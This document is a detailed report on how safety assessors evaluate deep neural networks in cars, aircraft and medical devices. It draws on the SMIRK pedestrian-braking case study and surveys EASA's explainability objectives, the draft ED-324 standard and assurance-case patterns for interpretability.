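# Explainability requirements for deep-learning components in safety-critical systems

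## What does a safety assessor check, and why is a deep network hard to check?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Engineers use such networks to recognise things in camera images, which hand-written programs do badly, and would like to use them in cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices, where a wrong output can kill. The developer usually has to convince a safety assessor, a person or body independent of the developer who judges whether there is enough evidence that the system is safe. Under an explainability requirement, this evidence must include an explanation, which a human can understand, of what the network does and why.

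The demand for explainability comes from how assessors check ordinary software. SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, is a useful example because *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its whole design together with its safety documents. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images unlike those in the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

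### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a system state that might lead to an accident. *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks to Argue Safety* (Borg, 2019) describes how automotive engineers list the hazards, assess how probable and how controllable each one is, look for root causes, and then write safety requirements that keep the system safe even when something goes wrong. The SMIRK team found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

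From these the team derived a safety requirement: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" half requires the network to identify pedestrians, and the "only if" half requires the component to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team also set numerical targets. For instance, the component must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 m and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m. Such targets mean little without the conditions under which they hold, and *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends writing the conditions into the requirement itself. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

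The amount of evidence an assessor expects depends on the component's assurance level, the grade of rigour it must meet given how severe its failure could be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the scheme in the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Each requirement takes its level from the hazard it addresses, and higher levels have more recommended techniques. Aviation has a similar scale, from DAL E to DAL A, the strictest. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have so far fitted machine-learning components into conventional aviation processes only up to DAL C, and only for selected applications such as reading runway signs.

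The developer gathers the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and contains 34 documents and data sets for one component on an empty simulated road.

A safety case depends on traceability, which means documented links from each safety requirement to the part that implements it and to the test that checks it. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that a trace in code is often just a comment above a function with the number of a requirement. Missing traces help an assessor find requirements that someone may have forgotten to implement, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody wanted.

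Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers refine high-level requirements into a software architecture and low-level requirements, write source code from these, and then test it. In the part of SMIRK that decides to brake, for example, a reviewer can read the line that compares the time to collision with four seconds and see which requirement it serves. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have run, so a braking branch that no test ran would appear in the coverage report. For critical code, engineers also check that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently of the others, a criterion called MC/DC.

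### What a deep network is

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In most of SMIRK's detector, f leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones. A layer is a group of neurons that process the output of earlier layers in parallel, and a deep network has many layers. SMIRK's detector is an off-the-shelf design, YOLOv5s, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters (the weights w and the offsets b).

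Many layers in image networks perform a convolution. The computer slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine pixel values by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Because the weights are the same at every position, a grid that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge appears. The next layer slides its own grids over the resulting map of responses, and so on.

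The training procedure finds the weights. It runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step η the other way,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

and repeats this many times. The SMIRK team ran through its training images ten times. The same calculus works on pixels as well as weights: a gradient with respect to the input shows how sensitive an output is to each pixel, and several explanation methods start from there.

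The product contains the inference model, which is the frozen and converted version of the trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers train networks on powerful computers with tools that may not suit aircraft hardware, and that moving a network to that hardware can introduce subtle discrepancies. An explanation of the trained network therefore applies to the product only if the conversion preserved the network's behaviour.

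### Where the checks break down

The first difficulty is writing the requirement, because even a word like "pedestrian" is hard to define. The DEEL certification workgroup, in its *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), cites the definition "a person going on foot", which read literally excludes anyone in a wheelchair. The group suggests that "person" would be closer to the intent, and notes that in some cases the data may be the only way to specify the function. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", since people seem to grasp such categories partly through examples. Partial rules are still possible, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but the training images have to supply the rest of the specification.

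So the data defines part of the requirement, which is easy to overlook. One SMIRK requirement is that the network identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures, but the team used only three of them in the training data: a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes.

The independent test used other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. With the anomaly detector switched on, the number of images in which the component missed a pedestrian rose from 4,255 to 7,017. All the additional misses happened at less than 50 m, and 2,546 of the 2,762 involved the construction worker. Across all figures, the component missed 3.2% at close range, which was still within its 7% limit. But each figure appears in about the same number of images, so the published counts imply a close-range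 miss rate of roughly 8% for the construction worker alone. Borg and colleagues found the anomaly detector highly unreliable on close-up images and disabled it for objects nearer than 10 m. The counts do not show whether the man's clothes, his size in the frame or something else triggers the rejection.

The next link in the chain is the design. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a network generally has none, because engineers use networks for tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, that they have failed to break into steps precise enough to program. Aravantinos and Diehl propose using the training data, the architecture and the training settings in place of the design, and the weights, together with the architecture that runs them, in place of source code. They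 gave reasons for this mapping but did not try it on a project. The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and one reviewer found the ideas rough. Salay and colleagues warn that any recognisable parts inside a trained network emerge during training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data, so an assessor could not count on finding the same parts in the next version.

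Code review is little better. A reviewer can read the software that runs the network, but the behaviour comes from the weights, and the reviewer cannot interpret a single weight of 0.031 by itself. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to learned components at all. That figure somewhat overstates the loss because it includes rules such as the ban on using one variable name for several purposes. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing boundary values, still apply unchanged, but the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the implementation step by step, cannot be used directly.

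Code coverage is also a poor check on a deep network. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so unexecuted code shows what the tests have missed. In a typical network, every input passes through practically all the arithmetic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) similarly reports that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of every network tested. But when neurons counted as covered only if they responded strongly, with an output above 0.75, the same inputs never covered more than 34% of them.

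Researchers have since devised finer coverage measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach, as well as a counterpart of MC/DC. These measures can distinguish a varied test set from a repetitive one, but an assessor can't read an uncovered neuron's sum and compare it with a requirement, as they could with an uncovered branch in ordinary code.

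### Where should the trace end?

At a seminar in January 2019, Borg asked what happens when a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a deep neural network. He said the link might continue to the code that calls the machine-learning library, the architecture, the weights or the training examples, among other places, and he suspected that assessors might want several of these. SMIRK gives a fair idea of how useful each would be.

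The library code is worth checking, and conventional methods work on it. But the same code with different weights would detect traffic cones, so checking it cannot show why the system should recognise people. Checking the architecture cannot show this either, because SMIRK uses YOLOv5s without modification.

A deep network's behaviour depends on its weights, which engineers can at least document formally. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) treats them as a "parameter data item", a DO-178C category for data that accompany the code. This lets an assessor confirm which weights are on board, but not what they do. Aravantinos and Diehl considered a more ambitious approach, tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They concede that software could generate these links automatically, but argue that a reviewer would understand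 neither the weights nor their connection to the data.

Developers can still trace requirements to the training examples, which people can inspect. The SMIRK team made a table linking its requirements to rules about the data. For instance, the requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm leads to rules on how tightly the labelled boxes must fit. Aravantinos and Diehl would split a broad requirement such as "urban traffic" into narrower ones, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, because the broad one would trace to every image in the set and so justify none in particular. They would also trace each version of the network to the previous one, with the measured improvement that justified the change. A conference reviewer, whose comments they printed, objected that tracing requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them.

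Data traces show only what the network had the opportunity to learn. If every pedestrian in the training images cast a shadow and no other object did, the network might have learned to detect shadows, and every trace would still be in order. Engineers call such a shadow a spurious feature, one that predicts the right answer in the data but has no proper connection with it.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people who build perception systems for cars. The interviewees described difficulty specifying requirements in advance, breaking them down, tracing them and writing specifications for data.

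Borg, Englund and Duran had already suggested a way to close this gap in a contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017). They wrote that a trace might end at the training examples, at a "safety cage" around the opaque network, or at a human-interpretable model of the network. SMIRK's anomaly detector and rules form such a cage. SMIRK has no interpretable model, and its networks do not explain their outputs, but Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for that one simulated road. An interpretable model would give explanation a formal role in the safety case, at the point where the chain of traces now stops.

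### Kinds of explanation

What counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a working group's definition, in which a representation of information explains something to a target group only if a typical member comes to understand it by working through the representation. In the working group's example, a navigation system leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on. The log of traffic messages would explain this to an engineer, but the driver needs an accident symbol on the map. For a safety case, the target group is the assessors, and a picture that helps a developer may not answer their question.

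Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the trained network as a whole. Engineers might fit a small decision tree that imitates SMIRK's detector over thousands of images and then read the tree. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as a heat map over a single camera frame that marks the pixels that raised the pedestrian score. EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses the terms item-level and output-level explanations. If the car brakes for a traffic cone, a local explanation is directly relevant to the incident. An assessor who must accept the detector's behavior on every frame the camera will ever record needs a global explanation, or many local explanations and an argument that they are representative.

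Explanations also differ in whether they are part of the network's own computation. A separate method computes a post hoc explanation after training. For example, software can derive a heat map from the gradient without changing the detector's output. A built-in explanation is a step in the computation that produces the output. For example, a detector could compare patches of each new image with stored patches from training images of pedestrians, then add up the similarities to get its score. These comparisons explain the score because the detector calculates the score from them.

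Engineers can apply post hoc methods to a network they already have, including YOLOv5s, but someone must then show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computes. Built-in comparisons require less of this extra evidence, but engineers have to choose the design before training, and a person may still misread why two patches count as similar.

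## What do regulators and standards ask an explanation to provide?

The most detailed published answer comes from aviation. In March 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, issued the second version of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The 283-page paper describes the evidence EASA expects from companies seeking approval for a machine-learning component. It is guidance, not law. It contains numbered objectives, most of which state what "the applicant should" do. Many are followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", a provisional account of how an applicant could meet the objective. Nineteen objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern explainability.

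EASA defines explainability as the ability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. An explanation is a piece of such information. EASA says the definition might change as research progresses.

Taken literally, this definition is demanding. A log of what the system did would not meet it, because it does not show how the system arrived at its results. A convincing but inaccurate picture of the computation would also fail, because it is not reliable. Several of the nineteen objectives require much less.

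### Who needs an explanation

EASA names four groups of people who need explanations: the engineers and data scientists who develop the application, the certification authorities who approve it, the pilots and air traffic controllers who work with it, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who later examine what it did.

EASA then merges the four groups into two. Developers, authorities and investigators all want a detailed view of the system's inner workings, so EASA puts them under "development & post-ops explainability". Pilots, controllers and other end users want explanations suited to their current task, which EASA calls "operational explainability".

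A safety assessor therefore falls into the same group as the developers whose work they check. The reasons EASA lists for this group include establishing causal relationships between input and output, finding the model's limits, exposing undesirable bias, explaining errors, and supporting certification and accident investigation. But developers and assessors would use an explanation differently. A developer can respond to an oddity in a heat map by retraining the network and checking whether it goes away, while an assessor who sees nothing odd has to decide how much weight to give that as evidence. EASA's list includes no guidance on making that decision.

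The amount of explanation depends on different things in the two cases. EASA expects every application to need development explainability, with the depth set mainly by how critical the component is. Operational explainability depends on how the human and the system divide the work:

- At Level 1A, the system only augments what a person perceives, for instance by improving a traffic display. EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing cockpit-design rules already require.
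- At Level 1B, the system helps a person to decide, for instance by proposing a diversion airport. The person needs an explanation in order to use the proposal.
- At Level 2, the system can also select and carry out actions, while the person keeps full oversight. Explanations help the two to cooperate and, with something like a virtual co-pilot, to negotiate.
- At Level 3A, the person steps in only when necessary, and needs enough information to know when to override the system.
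- At Level 3B, there is no end user and so nobody to explain anything to during operation.

A fully autonomous aircraft would thus depend entirely on the explanations that engineers, authorities and investigators receive before and after the flight.

### What the explanation of a network is for

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone, apart from end users, who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities, expected expertise and any assumptions about their training. For example, an applicant who plans to show heat maps to an assessor would have to record the assumption that the assessor can interpret them.

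Under EXP-02, the applicant should characterise what each of these people needs. In the anticipated means of compliance, EASA names three goals that explainability should at least support: "strengthening the input-output link", detecting residual bias in the trained or the inference model, and the absence of unintended behaviours. EASA states each goal in a few words without defining it, so applying the goals to SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, helps clarify them.

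The input-output link most naturally means how the network's output depends on its input. For SMIRK, an explanation would support this goal if it showed that the pedestrian score depends on the part of the image that contains the person. If the score depended on the person's shadow instead, the link would still exist, but it would be the wrong one. EASA's phrase covers both cases, but an assessor would have to tell them apart.

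Residual bias is the bias that remains after the developer has checked the data and trained the network. SMIRK often missed the construction worker, possibly because of such bias. An explanation of those rejections might narrow down the cause, so the team would know whether to collect more pictures of people in work clothes or more close-ups.

The third goal is the hardest because "absence" is a claim about every input the system might meet. A heat map can reveal that the detector reacts to a traffic cone, but even a thousand heat maps that reveal no problem cannot rule out other triggers. EASA asks only that explainability support the goal, so most of the evidence can come from testing and other sources.

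In EXP-03, EASA then asks the applicant to identify and document the methods that satisfy these needs. It allows explanations of the machine-learning item itself, of its individual outputs, or of both, and asks applicants to be clear about which they mean. Its examples come from a 2021 report it wrote with the avionics company Daedalean. For the network as a whole, the examples are pictures of its filters, artificially generated inputs, and the inputs that activate parts of the network most strongly. For single outputs, they are simple approximations that hold near one input, pictures of the network's internal activity, and saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels of an image. EASA calls this material illustrative because it applies mainly to convolutional networks for computer vision, and expects research to produce better techniques.

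EASA's vocabulary can cause confusion because it ties the scope of an explanation to when it is computed. It calls explanations of the whole item "a priori" and explanations of an output "post hoc". But engineers visualize a network's filters after training, even though the resulting pictures concern the whole network, and a built-in explanation of a single output is not post hoc in the usual sense. An applicant who writes "post hoc" in a certification plan should therefore say which meaning applies.

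Under these three objectives, the applicant lists the people who need explanations, describes their needs and picks the methods. EASA does not say how many outputs the applicant should explain or how well a method should perform, and at this point it does not ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful. An authority can still object that a method fails to satisfy a stated need, since EXP-03 uses the word "satisfying", but it would have to supply its own standard.

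EASA also treats explanations as secondary to learning assurance, its term for the planned activities that show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in the system's performance, and states that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical". But it concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design transparent enough, particularly for neural networks. Explanations are supposed to provide the missing transparency, but they do not replace the data checks and tests.

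### Confidence, monitoring and recording

EXP-04 to EXP-09 come under the same heading, but they mostly ask for data about how the network behaves in use.

Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in the component's output. This indication should be based on actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty, so an applicant could not simply present the network's score as a probability.

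The next three objectives cover monitoring in operation. Under EXP-05, the system checks that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. Each camera frame might be acceptable on its own while the mix of frames is unlike the training data, for example because an operator flies mostly at dusk. Under EXP-06, the system checks that its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries, and under EXP-07 it monitors the confidence values from EXP-04. EASA adds that explanations given to people should include the confidence value "as needed". Under EXP-08, the system records the results of this monitoring.

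None of this requires anyone to know why the network produced an output. SMIRK's anomaly detector does much the same job as an EXP-05 monitor, but it is itself a neural network, so its rejections were another thing to explain.

In EXP-09, EASA asks for a means of recording and retrieving the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA distinguishes three uses for these data. The operator monitors whether it is using the system safely, for instance through the flight-data programmes already required for some large aeroplanes. The applicant looks for deviations from expected behaviour, such as inputs gradually drifting away from the assumptions made during design. Investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents.

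The anticipated means of compliance are more concrete here than in EXP-01 to EXP-03. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system begins to operate, and continue while it runs. For routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and, where applicable, severity of each deviation. They should also allow someone to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. For accidents, EASA expects airborne systems to use a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power. Investigators should also receive tools to convert the data into a form people can analyse.

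A recording of this kind can make it possible to explain an output later, although it is not itself an explanation. If investigators have the complete inputs and the exact inference model, they can run the network again and apply a method such as a saliency map to the output. They could not do this if the recorder had kept only a summary of each camera image. An applicant who intends to rely on explanations after an accident therefore has to decide early how much of the input to store. EASA asks for "sufficient information" but does not specify the amount.

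### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The remaining ten objectives concern people who use the system while it is operating. EASA writes that explainability has to become measurable or assessable in practice, and it proposes five attributes for this purpose: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Under EXP-10, the first of these objectives, the applicant should determine the need for an explanation separately for each output that matters to the user's task.

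Understandability (EXP-11) means that the system presents explanations clearly and unambiguously. The user should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it.

An explanation is relevant (EXP-12) if the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate. This test is useful because it connects the explanation to something the user has to do. EASA gives an initial list of possible contents: the goal of an action, the context and assumptions of the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the elements of the situation it considered, any trade-offs it made, such as between economy and risk, and the sources of its data. Only two of these clearly require knowledge of the network's computation: the reasoning, which might include the weight given to each factor, and the elements of the situation that the system used.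 A developer could describe the goal, the training context and the data sources without looking inside the network.

EASA describes a trade-off in choosing an explanation's level of abstraction (EXP-13). A detailed explanation may give the pilot a better understanding, but it takes attention, and a pilot under time pressure may not absorb it. A terse one may not improve the pilot's understanding. The right amount of detail depends on the user's expertise, the situation and how much the user trusts the system. Where the system allows customisation, EXP-14 would let users adjust the amount themselves.

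EASA's link between trust and the level of detail in an explanation is questionable. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept fewer details, whereas users with little trust may ask for more. But a pilot who trusts the system too much would benefit most from seeing that the reason for its advice is weak, and a design that gives trusting users less detail could withhold that information. EASA recognises elsewhere in the same paper that an explanation need not increase trust, for instance when it warns of a malfunction.

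Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when explanations become available and whether users can request more. Some explanation takes place before the flight, since pilots who have learned in training how a system works can often interpret its actions themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the flight, the system should give information before any action that affects the conduct of the operation. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower the undercarriage, where the crew should know beforehand because the aircraft's performance will change. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, and the system can provide it later.

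The last attribute, validity (EXP-17), is the closest to faithfulness. The applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task. EASA does not define validity here or suggest a means of compliance, although it gives several paragraphs of advice on abstraction and timing. The objective also applies only to explanations for end users. EXP-01 to EXP-03 include no counterpart, even though a certification authority that relied on a misleading explanation might approve a faulty component for a whole fleet.

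Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, which also concern monitoring, users should receive training and procedures for handling the monitors' results, and the system should warn them about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

### Which components can apply at all

EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, it will not at first accept airborne components containing items at DAL A or B. For air traffic management, it likewise excludes levels 1 and 2 on the SWAL scale and levels 1 to 3 on the AL scale (level 1 is the strictest on both). For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only DAL D, SWAL 4 and AL 5. It also does not allow applicants to lower the assurance level of individual items inside the component.

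EASA does not yet accept deep-learning components at DAL A or B because some of the most challenging objectives have no means of compliance at those levels. It makes no exception for networks that come with a good explanation, so for now explainability is useful in practice for supporting applications at DAL C and below.

Industry is writing a standard with similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE will number the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE will number it ED-324. The committee started from much the same problem as EASA. Its 2021 statement of concerns cited the opaque design of machine-learning models and their lack of traceability to functional needs.

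The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the seventh draft, which covers supervised learning that takes place offline, before the component enters service. The draft extends to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. For airborne systems, DAL C matches EASA's 2024 limit. For air traffic management, the draft goes one step further than EASA, which excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2.

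The draft leaves out human factors, and therefore most of what EASA calls operational explainability. An applicant who followed the standard fully would still need another way to show that pilots can understand the system's advice. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

The committee otherwise relies on control of the development process and on measured performance. The safeguards listed in the slides include a hazard assessment, requirements for performance and data quality, a clear boundary around the machine-learning component, and objectives that become stricter as the safety effect increases, but not an explanation of the network. The slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, a runway-sign reader that meets its error limit under all the specified conditions satisfies the safety requirement, even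 if no one can say which features of the sign it uses. EASA's second and third goals under EXP-02 are harder to reconcile with this view, because the performance tests may not have measured residual bias or unintended behaviour.

ED-324 is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, brought about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. At that time, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, its half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft and gives 31 December 2026 as the new target. The supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027.

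### From guidance to regulation

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In its online summary of the proposal, EASA presents them as a response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 13, on transparency, and Article 14, on human oversight, bear on explanation. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which map EASA's ethics objectives to the Act, connect these articles with instructions for use that contain information on risks, and with preventing or minimising those risks. The Act affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA then writes the specifications for aircraft,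 air traffic management and the other aviation domains concerned. In practice, the explanations required for an aircraft component will therefore depend on EASA's rules.

EASA described the proposal to the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Its elements include explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA called operational explainability and human-centred design key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. Like the 2024 guidance, the proposal limits criticality at first and bars safety-related systems from learning in operation, so developers must retrain offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. The ban on learning in operation makes explanations more useful, because an explanation could become outdated if the network changed between flights.

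Pilots want to go further than this. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that a "black box" is unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. How demanding this is depends largely on whether tracking would be enough. The recordings under EXP-09 let an investigator track inputs and outputs, but understanding the processing in between takes more. EASA's guidance is less absolute. It accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the black box and provides for mitigation of the remaining risk.

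The November 2025 proposal is generic and would still have to be connected to existing aviation law. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the individual aviation domains. This is a large task, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking cover regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others, and EASA expects changes to all the related certification specifications.

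In September 2026, EASA summarised its work for the directors general of civil aviation in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). The paper lists the November 2025 proposal among recent activities but no second proposal. It also describes explainability more loosely than the 2024 guidance did. Under this description, users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the safety and operational context. The description omits how the system produces its results, which was the core of the 2024 definition. A developer could therefore meet much of it with good documentation, without examining the network's computation.

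The paper's suggested questions for authorities also place explanations under the human role, together with alerts, override and training. The questions under AI assurance concern the data sets and whether the developer has verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness. An authority that followed this list would ask how a pilot receives explanations, but nothing in the list would prompt it to request one for itself. The paper is a four-page conference summary and not a rule, so it is limited evidence of what regulators require.

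EASA is still extending its guidance. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third version of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new version adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI. Level 3 includes operations with no human end user present, and in the 2024 version EASA did not expect operational explanations for these.

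The table compares what each text asks for and where it stood in October 2026.

| Text | Status | What it asks for | Does it ask for an explanation of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Guidance since March 2024; third version proposed in June 2026 | A list of the people who need explanations, their needs and suitable methods | Recommends one, leaves the choice of method to the applicant and names methods only as illustrations |
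| EASA Concept Paper, EXP-04 to EXP-09 | As above | Confidence values, monitoring and recordings | No |
| EASA Concept Paper, EXP-10 to EXP-19 | As above | Explanations and warnings that end users can act on | Recommends explanations of outputs from Level 1B upwards, some of which need no insight into the network |
| NPA 2025-07, as Halldale reports it | Proposed rules, published November 2025 | Robustness, explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight | Includes explainability, with an emphasis on operators |
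| ED-324 / ARP6983, as SAE International and EUROCAE presented it | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Controlled development and measured performance, up to DAL C | Not among the safeguards presented |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | In force since August 2024, with obligations in phases | Transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems | For aviation, depends on EASA's rules |

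## Which claims in a safety case can an explanation support?

EASA leaves the choice of explanations to the applicant, so an assessor has to work out what each one proves, which depends on the claim it is meant to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. A heat map of one of SMIRK's camera frames is an artefact that becomes evidence only when the developer states a claim and explains why the map is relevant to it.

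Four claims are worth separating, because they call for different explanations and different supporting evidence:

- The network uses the right features.
- No hidden behaviour remains within the ODD, meaning behaviour that no requirement calls for and no test has revealed.
- The developer has understood and corrected a given failure.
- The operator can tell when to distrust an output.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, SMIRK's detector might respond to the pedestrian's body in every test image, but the driver might still get no warning when the detector cannot recognise a figure.

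In the DEEL workgroup's white paper, Delseny and colleagues write that explanations can serve two purposes in certification, giving the authority confidence in the system and helping the end user operate it. The claim about distrusting outputs relates to helping the end user, and the other three relate to giving the authority confidence.

### A pattern for the argument

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable outline for this part of a safety case. The outline is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides claims into narrower claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The developer specifies the model or component, what "interpretable" means in that context, and who needs the explanation, when and where.

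Three narrower claims support the top one. The developer must have chosen a method that produces the type of explanation needed and is faithful enough to the model. The explanation must reach the right audience at the right time and in the right setting. For example, a doctor may need an explanation of every diagnosis a tool makes, while a car's behavior may need explaining only after an incident. Finally, the audience must be able to understand the format.

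Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians follow much the same steps, so Ward and Habli argue that clinicians can understand the system's logic even though nobody has interpreted either network. Ward and Habli also call the explanation faithful by definition, because the map is part of the computation.

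The tissue map supports one of the four claims well. A clinician who sees that the first network has drawn the tissues wrongly has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the map does not show which features of the scan the first network used, or which parts of the map the second network relied on, so an assessor would need other evidence to judge whether either network uses the right features.

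The pattern also covers only interpretability, so an assessor could accept every box in the diagram without learning whether the system is safe. Ward and Habli therefore want it inside a wider assurance case and tell developers to begin by asking why their project needs interpretability at all. Ward gives two possible answers in *Interpretability requirements*: one project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another can't permit an accident and needs to predict what the model will do. Ward and Habli left testing the pattern with practitioners to future work.

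### The network uses the right features

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built a partial safety argument for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia.

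The network uses 25 features, such as blood pressure and ventilator settings. Jia and colleagues measured how well it separates the two groups of patients on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.923, while logistic regression, a simpler model that people can often interpret directly, scored 0.827. The researchers chose the network for its performance and used post hoc methods to explain it.

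The researchers calculated feature attributions and averaged them over the whole data set to find out which features mattered. The patient's level of sedation ranked highest, followed by the oxygen content of the inhaled air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. This ranking matched the views of the clinicians they consulted and the medical literature, including a published weaning checklist.

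This is reasonable evidence that the network has learned something medically sensible, but an average can hide a feature that matters greatly for a few patients. Agreement with clinicians also shows that the ranking is plausible, but not that it is faithful. The safety argument supports the attribution method with general technical reasons for choosing it. Testing the scores on this network would have provided stronger evidence.

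The developer also needs an independent account of which features the model should use. In this case, that account was a medical checklist. For pedestrian detection, the nearest equivalent is the outline of the person in the image, but Jia and colleagues warn that the regions in a saliency map may not correspond to anything a human would name. They suggest using concept-based explanations for images instead.

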